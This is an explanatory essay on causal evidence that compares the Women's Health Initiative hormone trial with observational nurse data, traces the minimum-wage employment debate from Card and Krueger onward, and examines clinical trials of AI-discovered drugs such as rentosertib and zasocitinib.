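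The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then tested the combined therapy in a randomised trial. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports that 40 American centres enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. A computer assigned 8,506 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to a matching placebo. The investigators had planned to follow the women for about 8.5 years but stopped after an average of 5.2, because the increase in breast cancer had passed a limit set in advance and the overall harms outweighed the benefits.

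The table gives the number of women with each outcome. The hazard ratio is the rate of an outcome in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so a value above 1 means the outcome occurred at a higher rate in the hormone group.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 |
| Breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 1.26 | 1.00–1.59 |
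| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 1.41 | 1.07–1.85 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 | 2.13 | 1.39–3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 | 0.63 | 0.43–0.92 |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.98 |
| Death from any cause | 231 | 218 | 0.98 | 0.82–1.18 |

The extra coronary risk was small in absolute terms. Among 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there would be about 37 cases instead of 30. The evidence for any extra risk was also modest. The investigators had checked the data repeatedly as they came in, and an interval that allows for this runs from 0.85 to 1.97. Even that wider interval excludes the nurses' 0.61. The two estimates are about five standard errors apart, so chance doesn't explain the disagreement.

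### Healthier women and missed heart attacks

Many researchers suspected confounding by health and income. CMAJ reported on a Swedish study that followed 1,201 women for 24 years. The 15% who eventually used hormones had lower blood pressure, exercised more, were less often obese and had higher social status than the rest. They would probably have had fewer heart attacks even without hormones. *Observational studies adjusting for socioeconomic status and lifestyle show no association* summarises a review of studies up to December 2000. The title refers to the association between hormone therapy and coronary disease.

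Confounding can't easily account for the whole gap among the nurses. They all had the same profession, so they differed less in education and income than women in general. And if the hormone users had fewer heart attacks because they were already healthier, they should also have had fewer strokes. Those on combined therapy had 45% more strokes than women who had never used hormones, close to the 41% increase in the trial.

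The second possible explanation was the way researchers had counted users. In the WHI trial, the coronary risk ratio fell from 1.78 in the first year to 1.15, 1.06 and 0.99 in the next three. Suppose a nurse started hormones six months after returning a questionnaire and had a heart attack three months later. Prentice (2008) explains in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research* that the researchers would count her heart attack against the non-users, because her last questionnaire listed her as one. If she had no heart attack before the next questionnaire, they would count her as a user from then on. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* describes the same problem in observational studies generally, where most hormone users were already past the early period of higher risk when follow-up began.

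This explains less than it first seems to, because leaving out the trial's first year still gives a ratio of about 1.14 (121 cases in the hormone group and 99 in the placebo group), far from 0.61. The decline over time is also uncertain, since the trial's fifth-year ratio was 2.38 and the overall trend wasn't statistically significant.

An earlier trial, HERS, had found a clearer version of the pattern in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review from June 2026, the hazard ratio was 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in years four and five, and averaged 0.99. The review warns against reading the 0.67 as a benefit. If hormones cause early heart attacks in the most vulnerable women, those who remain in the hormone group are less vulnerable than those who remain in the placebo group, and randomisation no longer makes the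 groups comparable.

### Analysing the nurses as if they were in a trial

*Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) describes target trial emulation, a general way to avoid such errors. Researchers first specify the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, which treatments they would compare and when follow-up starts. They then analyse the observational data to imitate that trial as closely as possible.

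Hernán, Alonso and colleagues had already done this with the Nurses' Health Study in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008). They treated each two-year interval as the start of a new small trial comparing women who had just started combined therapy with eligible women who hadn't. A woman who didn't start in one interval could enter again in the next, up to eight times. The researchers followed everyone from the start of each trial and, like the WHI investigators, kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones.

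| Analysis of the nurses' data | First two years | Whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Women kept in their original group | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Adjusted for women who changed treatment | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |

The large protective effect disappeared, although the data came from the same study. The first row could hide a benefit because it counts women as users even if they soon stopped taking hormones. The second row includes women only while they kept to their original choice, and gives extra weight to those who resemble the women who dropped out. The result over the whole follow-up was still close to 1.

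Hernán and colleagues concluded that the remaining disagreement with the trial was largely due to how long researchers had followed the women and how long after menopause the women had started hormone therapy. Chance could also explain it, because the trial's final estimate of 1.24 differs from 0.96 by only about 1.7 standard errors.

The paper's authors disagreed about what it meant. Hernán recalls on his web page that they negotiated the wording for several years, that one withdrew his name after the journal had accepted the paper, and that some of the others published critical commentaries on it.

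Prentice, a WHI statistician, praised the reanalysis but cautioned that without trial data it is hard to judge whether such adjustments have worked. He questioned whether anyone would have found the early rise in heart disease without the trial. The reanalysis also has the same weakness as a climate model's hindcast, because its authors already knew the trial's result. Prentice and his colleagues had analysed women who joined the WHI but weren't in its trials. Once they allowed for time since starting hormones, the results for heart disease and blood clots agreed closely with the trials. Hormone users still seemed to have fewer strokes than the trials would predict, which suggests that some confounding remained.

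Observational findings from the Nurses' Health Study generally have a poor record. *Results of Observational Studies* (Tai, Grey and Bolland, 2014) identified 19 associations from the study that others had since tested in randomised trials, and at most a quarter of the trials agreed with the study. Emulating a trial removes errors caused by bad timing, but it can adjust only for measured differences between women.

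### Whether starting earlier helps

Women in the WHI trial were 63 on average, whereas most women who choose hormones start near the menopause. Supporters of the timing hypothesis argue that oestrogen protects healthy arteries but harms those that already contain fatty deposits. If so, the study of nurses and the trial could both be roughly correct for different women.

Hernán and colleagues found some support for this. The hazard ratio was 0.84 for nurses who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for those who started later, a difference that chance could produce fairly easily (p = 0.08). Adjusting for changes in treatment widened the gap, with ratios of 0.54 and 1.20 (p = 0.01), but the confidence interval for the 0.54 ran from 0.19 to 1.51.

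The WHI trials produced mixed evidence on whether the effect of hormone therapy depends on age. In 2002 the investigators saw no notable difference by age. In 2007 they pooled the combined-therapy trial with a second one, in which 10,739 women without a womb took oestrogen alone or a placebo. The pooled hazard ratio was 0.76 for women less than ten years past the menopause, 1.10 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.28 for those twenty or more years past it. A later report separated the two treatments. For women in their fifties, the ratio was 0.60 with oestrogen alone and 1.34 with the combination, and both confidence intervals included 1. So the hint of benefit in younger women came from oestrogen alone, which women with a womb can't safely take.

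In the most favourable trial, run in Denmark, investigators randomised 1,006 healthy women with an average age of 49.7 to hormones or no treatment, according to NEJM Clinician. After ten years, 16 women in the hormone group and 33 in the untreated group had died, developed heart failure or had a heart attack. But the investigators had designed the trial to study bone loss, the women knew whether they were taking hormones, and there were only 49 events.

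Two American trials, ELITE and KEEPS, used ultrasound to measure the thickness of an artery wall in the neck. This is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In ELITE, oestrogen slowed the thickening in women who started early but not in those who started late. In KEEPS, all the women started within three years of the menopause, and hormones made no significant difference.

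A decisive trial would have to be very large, because heart attacks are rare at this age. Grodstein and colleagues counted 174 coronary events per 100,000 a year among nurses aged 55 to 59 who had never used hormones. A trial would need about 380 events, or roughly 25,000 women followed for ten years, to have 80% power to detect a 25% reduction. The present evidence suggests that hormones do little coronary harm to most healthy women who start early, but it is too weak to show that they prevent heart disease.

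### The change to American labels

US regulators have now adopted the timing hypothesis. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would remove boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, from more than 20 hormone products, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The warnings being removed concern cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. New labels will recommend starting within ten years of the menopause or before age 60, according to Femtech Insider's *FDA Removes Black Box Warnings from Menopausal HRT Products* (2025). Products that supply oestrogen alone to the whole body keep their boxed warning about cancer of the womb's lining, which preserves the emphasis on adding a second hormone, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6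 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026).

The FDA says that 29 companies proposed new labels at its request and that it approved the first six in February 2026. It approved three more, all for skin patches, on 30 October. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that the warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer still appear further down in the patches' prescribing information. The article adds that the FDA convened no advisory committee of outside experts, and that officials told reporters they could supply the supporting evidence later.

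Doctors disagreed about the decision. Marty Makary, who headed the FDA when it announced the change, had called the old label outdated. The cancer specialists' society ASCO, quoted by Consultant360, responded that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that act on the whole body. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that broad changes could make the harms less visible to women with a history of hormone-sensitive cancer.

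The old boxed warning was a poor guide for a healthy 52-year-old with severe hot flushes. Ungar (2026), in *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, reports a growing consensus that doctors should treat such symptoms. But the FDA went further. According to Pharmacy Times, the benefits the agency attributes to starting hormone therapy early include lower rates of death, cardiovascular disease and Alzheimer's disease. At least for heart disease, the trials don't establish this benefit, and an advisory committee could have pointed that out.

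The WHI tested only tablets, not patches. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish emulation from 2024, found no increase in cardiovascular disease among women who started patches. This is reassuring, but there is no large trial of patches to check it against.

### Fast food in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

Economists who study minimum wages have only observational data. The simplest theory of the labour market predicts that employers will hire fewer workers if workers cost more. In another theory, an employer with few competitors keeps pay low and accepts that some jobs will go unfilled, so a moderate minimum wage can raise both pay and employment. Economists therefore need evidence to determine whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment, and by how much.

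On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour (18.8%). Neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its minimum at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment*, Card and Krueger (1994) collected staffing figures from 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. The table gives the average staff per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half.

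| State | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

They subtracted Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 workers per restaurant

The estimated gain is about 13% of New Jersey's starting employment level. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's removes any fixed difference between the states, such as Pennsylvania's larger restaurants, and any change that affected both equally, such as a national recession. The method works only if employment in the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel. Most of the estimated gain comes from a fall in Pennsylvania's employment, so the estimate would be wrong if something local had hurt restaurants there that year.

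Card and Krueger checked this by comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Some already paid more than $5 an hour, so the law hardly affected them. Their employment grew at the same rate as Pennsylvania's, while restaurants that had to raise pay expanded. This made it less likely that a purely local problem in Pennsylvania explained the result.

In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, Neumark and Wascher repeated the comparison using payroll records instead of survey answers. For comparable restaurants, Card and Krueger's data implied a 17.6% rise in employment relative to Pennsylvania, but the payroll data implied a 4.6% fall. The corresponding elasticities, or percentage changes in employment for each 1% rise in the minimum wage, were 0.93 and −0.24.

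The payroll records also had problems. Richard Berman, a restaurant-industry lobbyist, had assembled the first set, as Card and Krueger (2000) noted in their published reply. In an earlier version, *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (1998), they traced the conflict to a small group of restaurants under one owner, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania data. Trends also differed greatly between restaurants that reported weekly, fortnightly and monthly, perhaps for seasonal reasons. After allowing for this, Card and Krueger found that hours worked had grown equally in both states. Their reply removed the evidence of job losses but did not support the 13% gain they had originally reported.

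### Which places make a fair comparison

Even with perfect records, the study would have left room for doubt because its 410 restaurants were in only two states. Surveying more restaurants in those states would not have solved this problem, just as testing more mice in one laboratory does not show whether a result holds in others.

Other economists compared all the states over many years, and often found employment elasticities of −0.1 to −0.3 for teenagers. But states that raise their minimum wage are more often in the north-east or on the west coast, and their economies may grow at different rates from those of other states for unrelated reasons. In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich compared only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. For restaurants, the standard method gave an elasticity of about −0.18, and the border comparison gave about 0.02.

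Neumark, Ian Salas and Wascher objected in 2014 that a neighbouring county isn't necessarily the most similar one. They used past employment trends to choose the comparison places and found job losses again. Neighbouring counties can also affect each other, for example if workers cross the border for better pay. The dispute had moved from the records to which places to compare, much as the 29 teams with the football data had disagreed over which players to compare.

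In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer tested the comparison itself by counting jobs at each wage level around 138 state minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016. If the minimum rises to $10, jobs paying $9 should disappear. If employers raise those workers' pay, the same number of jobs should appear at $10 or slightly above, and any shortfall is the number of jobs lost. Jobs below the new minimum fell by about 1.8% of total employment, and jobs at or just above it rose by about 2.1%. Low-wage employment was therefore roughly unchanged over the next five years, although the margin of error allowed for some losses.

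A minimum wage should have almost no effect on jobs that pay far more, so a change in those jobs is a sign of a bad comparison. Cengiz and colleagues found no such change with their own method. When they applied the older all-state method, much of the apparent job loss was among better-paid workers. This is the best argument that the older estimates overstated job losses, though it applies less well to minimum-wage increases larger than those in the data.

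Seattle's minimum wage increase was one of the larger ones. Ekaterina Jardim and colleagues reported in 2017 that when the city's minimum reached $13, hours in low-paid jobs fell by about 9%, while hourly pay in those jobs rose by only about 3%. Their records included detailed hours, which most datasets lack, but they had to leave out firms with several locations, including many chains. A team at Berkeley studied Seattle's restaurants over a similar period and found no job losses.

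The argument resumed in 2024, when California raised the minimum wage for fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that the increase had reduced fast-food employment by 2.7%, or about 18,000 jobs, compared with the rest of the country. Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found higher pay and no job losses. Melo, Neumark and colleagues studied the question using data on individual establishments in *We've Got You Covered* (2026).

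### Publication bias and rival reviews

Averaging all these studies could mislead, because journals may have preferred some results to others. Card and Krueger tested for this in 1995. If an effect is real, a study with four times as much data should produce an estimate about twice as many standard errors from zero. In the published studies of minimum wages, larger samples didn't produce this increase, which suggested that researchers or editors had favoured results just past the threshold for significance.

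Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley extended the test in 2009 to 1,474 estimates from 64 American studies. The average elasticity was −0.19, but the most precise estimates clustered near zero, and the less precise ones were mostly negative. Without selection, imprecise estimates should fall on both sides of the precise ones. After correcting for selection, the elasticity was about −0.01. The correction assumes that more precise studies are more trustworthy, but a study with a bad comparison group can be very precise.

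The reviewers who read the studies one by one also disagree. Neumark and Peter Shirley concluded in 2022 that 79% of the American papers they examined found job losses, with clearer evidence for teenagers and less educated workers. Dube and Zipperer reviewed 72 published studies in 2024 and described most effects as small. They used a different elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in affected workers' actual pay, and found a median of −0.13.

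The two reviews' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Most studies can find a loss even if the typical loss is small, and the 79% figure doesn't measure the size of the losses. With an elasticity of −0.13, a 10% pay rise reduces the group's employment by 1.3%, so its total pay still rises by about 8.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much weight one gives to the people who lose work. Moderate increases seem most likely to cause small average job losses or none. Estimates for large increases such as California's are too few and too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion.

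The argument remains heated outside the journals. Reason's *A flawed minimum wage study* (2026) attacked a 2024 paper that found no job losses, calling its result statistically significant but almost certainly misleading.

### Having a trial to check against

The WHI trial estimated the effect of one tablet and also gave epidemiologists a result against which to check their methods. When they corrected the starting point of follow-up, the estimate from the nurses' data moved closer to the trial's. Labour economists have no such result for minimum wages. People can therefore distrust whichever comparison contradicts their expectations, whether it's the border comparison, which finds no job losses, or the all-state comparison, which finds some. This is a form of Collins's regress. Counting jobs that the law shouldn't affect partly avoids the problem, because both sides can agree beforehand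 on what a sound method should find there.

Nobody has randomly assigned minimum wages to whole labour markets. A trial that raised pay at a few randomly chosen restaurants would not show the effect of a minimum wage law, because competitors outside the trial could keep prices low and take those restaurants' customers, whereas a law raises costs for all of them. To test a law, the government would have to randomise entire cities or states, of which there are few, and keep legislators from changing the wage for years.

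The results of such a trial might also not apply beyond the conditions it tested, a limitation that has prolonged the hormone dispute. The WHI enrolled women who were 63 on average, and doctors still disagree about what its results mean for women of 50. If a trial raised the minimum wage from $8 to $10 and found no job losses, economists would still disagree about a rise from $16 to $20.

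## Clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs

Regulators usually require randomised trials before they approve a new drug, and AI-discovered drugs must pass the same trials as any others. A drug is called AI-discovered if an AI system helped to design the molecule or to choose its target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug acts on). The trials take about ten years, and AI has so far sped up mainly the work that comes before them.

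### Three phases, and Eroom's law

| Stage | Participants | Main question | Average length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100, usually healthy | Which doses are safe? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Are there signs that it works? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 3.3 years | 58% |
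| Regulator's review | None | Is the evidence good enough? | 1.3 years | 91% |

The lengths and pass rates are averages for 2011–2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group. Multiplying the four rates gives 7.9%, so about 1 in 13 drugs that enter phase 1 wins approval, after an average of 10.5 years.

Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first test of whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. Earlier evidence of benefit comes from cells and animals, and those results often fail to replicate even in other laboratories.

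In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. They blamed several causes. A new drug has to improve on all the good, cheap ones already available, and regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies also spent heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against single targets, although the results were poor predictors of what would work in patients. A 2020 follow-up found that the decline had stopped around 2010, but the number of drugs approved per billion dollars had not returned to its earlier level.

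Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that the quality of early tests matters far more than their number. In their model, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 could help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If they are right, an AI system that designs molecules faster will help much less than one that picks better targets.

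### Rentosertib, from 2019 to 2030

Rentosertib is a test of both abilities. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drugs pirfenidone and nintedanib, which regulators approved in 2014, slow the disease but don't reverse it.

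In 2019 Insilico Medicine's PandaOmics software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among possible targets, using scientific literature, patents and molecular data from scarred tissue. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. According to the company's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, it chose its candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after identifying the target, a step that usually takes two and a half to four years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe enough to continue.

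The phase 2a trial (an early, small phase 2 trial) enrolled 71 patients in China and ended in August 2024. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, 17 patients took a placebo, 18 took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, and 18 took 60 mg once a day. The investigators measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg once-daily group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

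In China, Insilico then skipped the larger phase 2b trial that would normally come next, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026. The trial will compare once-daily rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. The company announced the trial's first dose in September. It expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and possibly win approval by September 2030, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

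On that schedule, rentosertib will have taken about eleven years from target to approval, and AI will have saved between one and two and a half years. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that once a candidate exists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### What 71 patients could show

The phase 2a trial mainly tested safety. Rates of side effects were similar in all four groups, but *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib. Of the 18 patients on 60 mg once daily, 12 (67%) completed the course, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

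The evidence that the drug works is weak. The 98.4 mL gain is significantly different from zero, but it is measured against the same patients before treatment. Randomisation makes only the comparison with placebo fair, and that difference is 118.7 mL. Combining the two published intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 mL for this difference, which includes zero.

The average loss on placebo also changed, from 62.3 mL in the company's first announcement, which GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate* covered, to 20.3 mL in the published paper. In a group of 17, a single reading wrong by about 700 mL can shift the average that much. Such an error is possible, since two patients' results had changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. The published paper includes an analysis without these two patients.

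The company also stresses that higher doses did better, but 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day are the same daily amount. Only the once-daily group had a meaningful improvement in cough, according to GEN. This could be a real effect, because a single large dose produces a higher peak in the blood, but with 18 patients per group it could easily be chance. Much larger trials can also give inconsistent results across doses. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a phase 3 trial of a rival drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 patients. The 60 mg dose significantly improved lung capacity compared with placebo, but the 120 mg dose missed significance.

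Withdrawals make the comparison even less certain. One of the published analyses estimates the missing results by assuming that patients who left would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. If patients left because they were getting worse, this assumption makes the drug look better than it is.

### Lung capacity as a surrogate

Lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint, like the artery measurements in the hormone trials. Patients care mainly about breathlessness, staying out of hospital and survival. Lung capacity is a reasonable surrogate for survival. Spagnolo and Maher (2024), in *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, cite an analysis of 1,819 patients from ten trials in which each 2.5% fall in capacity over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death.

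But this shows only that sicker patients lose capacity faster. To judge drugs by a surrogate, researchers need to know that drugs which improve the surrogate also improve what patients care about. Several drugs for lung fibrosis did well at first and then failed.

| Drug | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients: +25 mL on the drug, −70 mL on placebo at 12 weeks | 1,306 patients: no benefit, more deaths |
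| Zinpentraxin alfa | Slower decline over 28 weeks | 664 patients: no benefit |
| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients: 60% less decline over 48 weeks | 356 patients: −260 mL on the drug, −330 mL on placebo, not significant |
| Bexotegrast | 72 mL better than placebo at 12 weeks on the lower dose | More deaths, hospital stays and worsening disease |

*Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* gives the figures for ziritaxestat's early trial, and Spagnolo and Maher describe the other results for the first three drugs. Ziritaxestat's early difference of 95 mL was close to rentosertib's. Zinpentraxin alfa's apparent benefit came from three patients with extreme readings and disappeared when researchers excluded those patients.

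A larger trial could correct mistakes of this kind, but bexotegrast had a different problem. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the higher dose's advantage over placebo in lung capacity shrank from 46 mL at 12 weeks to 8 mL at 24 weeks. Patients on the drug were more likely than those on placebo to die or be hospitalized with breathing trouble, and its maker, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped developing it for IPF in 2025. The surrogate gave the wrong answer, and measuring it in more patients at 12 weeks would have made that answer look more certain. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* describes a similar reversal. The higher dose held off the decline in lung capacity until week 10, but by week 26 those patients had lost more than the control group.

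Promising early results sometimes hold up in larger, longer trials. Nerandomilast did well in a 12-week trial and also slowed the decline in lung function over a year in a phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients. The FDA approved it in October 2025.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is long enough to show whether a benefit fades, but its 320 patients may be too few to detect one. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* gives figures for the American placebo group that imply a standard deviation of about 270 mL in the yearly change in forced vital capacity. If half the patients in the rentosertib trial take the drug and results vary as much, the trial will have 80% power to detect a difference of about 85 mL a year. In its full trial, nerandomilast's higher dose reduced the yearly loss by about 69 mL. If rentosertib works equally well, its trial has about a 60% chance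 of detecting the benefit.

### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-discovered"

Another drug, zasocitinib, is much closer to approval. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The American companies Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed it, and the Japanese drug maker Takeda bought it in 2023 for $4 billion plus possible later payments.

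In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill met all its goals in two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. AJMC's *Zasocitinib Hits Phase 3 End Points in Plaque Psoriasis* (2025) reports that after 16 weeks more than half of the patients taking it had improved by at least 90% on the standard severity scale, and about 30% had completely clear skin. About a third had reached clear skin in the phase 2b trial of 259 patients, so the effect was only slightly smaller in phase 3. Psoriasis treatments are easier to test than IPF treatments because doctors can see within weeks whether the disease itself has improved, without relying on a surrogate measure.

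The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether this counts as a success for AI depends on the definition of AI. Schrödinger's main method calculates how tightly a proposed molecule will bind to its target from the physical forces between their atoms. Each drop of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole in the calculated energy means the molecule binds ten times as tightly. Chemists can compare thousands of molecules this way and make only the best. The calculation is a simulation and doesn't learn from data, although Schrödinger also uses machine learning to extend it to more molecules. People had chosen the target, an immune enzyme called TYK2, based on earlier research.

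Those who count zasocitinib as AI-discovered argue that software searched a vast number of possible molecules and found a good one, which is what AI drug discovery is meant to do. Insilico evidently uses a narrower definition. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) called the rentosertib trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, although zasocitinib had entered phase 3 almost three years earlier.

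Zasocitinib is good evidence for designing molecules by computer, whether or not the method is called AI, but it is not evidence about whether AI can choose targets. When its phase 3 trials began, the FDA had already approved another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, so researchers knew that blocking the enzyme helped patients. In a later head-to-head trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting effect. Since both drugs act on the same target, the gap must come mostly from the molecules and the doses chosen, though this is only one pair of drugs.

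### Candidates that failed

REC-994 came from Recursion, a company in Utah that uses software to analyse microscope images of cells. Its founders had switched off a gene in human blood-vessel cells to imitate cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which leaky vessels in the brain can bleed. They tested about 2,100 known compounds for any that made the damaged cells look like healthy ones. REC-994 was one that did, so the software had found a new use for an existing molecule.

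In 2024 Recursion reported on a one-year phase 2 trial in 62 patients. The drug was safe, and brain scans showed some signs that the higher dose shrank the lesions, but neither patients nor doctors saw an improvement in symptoms. In May 2025 the company dropped the drug because longer follow-up hadn't confirmed the shrinkage. Two surrogate measures, first the appearance of cells in a dish and then the size of lesions on a scan, had wrongly suggested that the drug would work.

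Buntz mentions two earlier failures. BenevolentAI, a British company, used AI to pick the targets of BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. In a 2023 trial, it was safe but reduced itching and inflammation no better than placebo. Exscientia, also British, used AI to design the cancer drug EXS-21546. The company stopped its early trial the same year after concluding that it would struggle to find a dose both strong enough and safe. Failures like these are common with conventional drugs too, so they don't show that AI does worse.

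### Counting the successes

The most widely cited count comes from Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 looked at AI-discovered drugs that had finished a trial phase by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded (88%), and in phase 2, 4 of 10 (40%). The historical rates are 52% and 29%. If the AI rates held up and the later stages went as usual, the share of drugs winning approval would be

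0.88 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 19%

This would be more than twice the historical 7.9%. But the phase 2 rate is based on only ten drugs, and its 95% interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs might do much worse than average or much better. The phase 1 rate is more precise, with an interval of 68% to 97%.

Comparing the phase 1 success rate of AI-discovered drugs with the historical rate may be unfair. In the historical rate, a drug counts as a failure if its owner drops it for commercial reasons, even when the trial went well. A large company with fifty drugs often does this, whereas a start-up with two will usually continue development. Many AI companies have also chosen well-known targets that were already known from other drugs to be reasonably safe to block. Conventionally discovered drugs for the same targets might have passed phase 1 just as often.

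Companies also decide which drugs to advertise as AI-discovered, and they have a reason to stop using the label for drugs that fail. There are so few drugs that if analysts removed one of the four phase 2 successes because it owed little to AI, the success rate would fall from 40% to 33%. Analysts could avoid most of this problem by listing every drug and the role of AI in it before phase 1 begins, as psychologists do when they preregister a study.

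### Testing the method takes longer than testing a drug

A patient needs to know whether one drug works, and a good phase 3 trial can answer that. An investor or a government may want to know whether AI finds better drugs in general, and for that purpose each drug is a single observation. Suppose 10% of conventional drugs that enter trials win approval, and the true rate for AI-discovered drugs is 20%. To have 80% power to detect the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of programmes needed is

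n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 85

All 85 drugs must have either been approved or failed. Insilico, one of the most productive companies in the field, had clearance to start human trials for 13 drugs by July 2026, so no single company is likely to supply enough. Pooling drugs from many companies would reach 85 sooner, but the result would be an average across very different methods.

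The formula also treats the 10% as exactly known. A fairer test would compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional ones for similar diseases over the same years, and it would need about 200 drugs in each group. Drugs from the same company or against the same target tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the required number further.

Researchers can get an earlier answer by looking only at phase 2, because they don't have to wait for phase 3 and the regulator's decision. Detecting a rise in the phase 2 pass rate from 29% to 40% would still take about 140 completed programmes. Detecting a rise to 50% would take only about 40, so a large improvement could show up fairly soon.

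An early count of finished programmes will also overstate the failure rate, because a drug that fails usually does so years before a successful one would reach approval. Because a programme takes about a decade, the final count will reflect old software. Rentosertib's result in 2029 will test a target that PandaOmics picked in 2019, and Insilico has changed its system a great deal since then.

### Shortening the check

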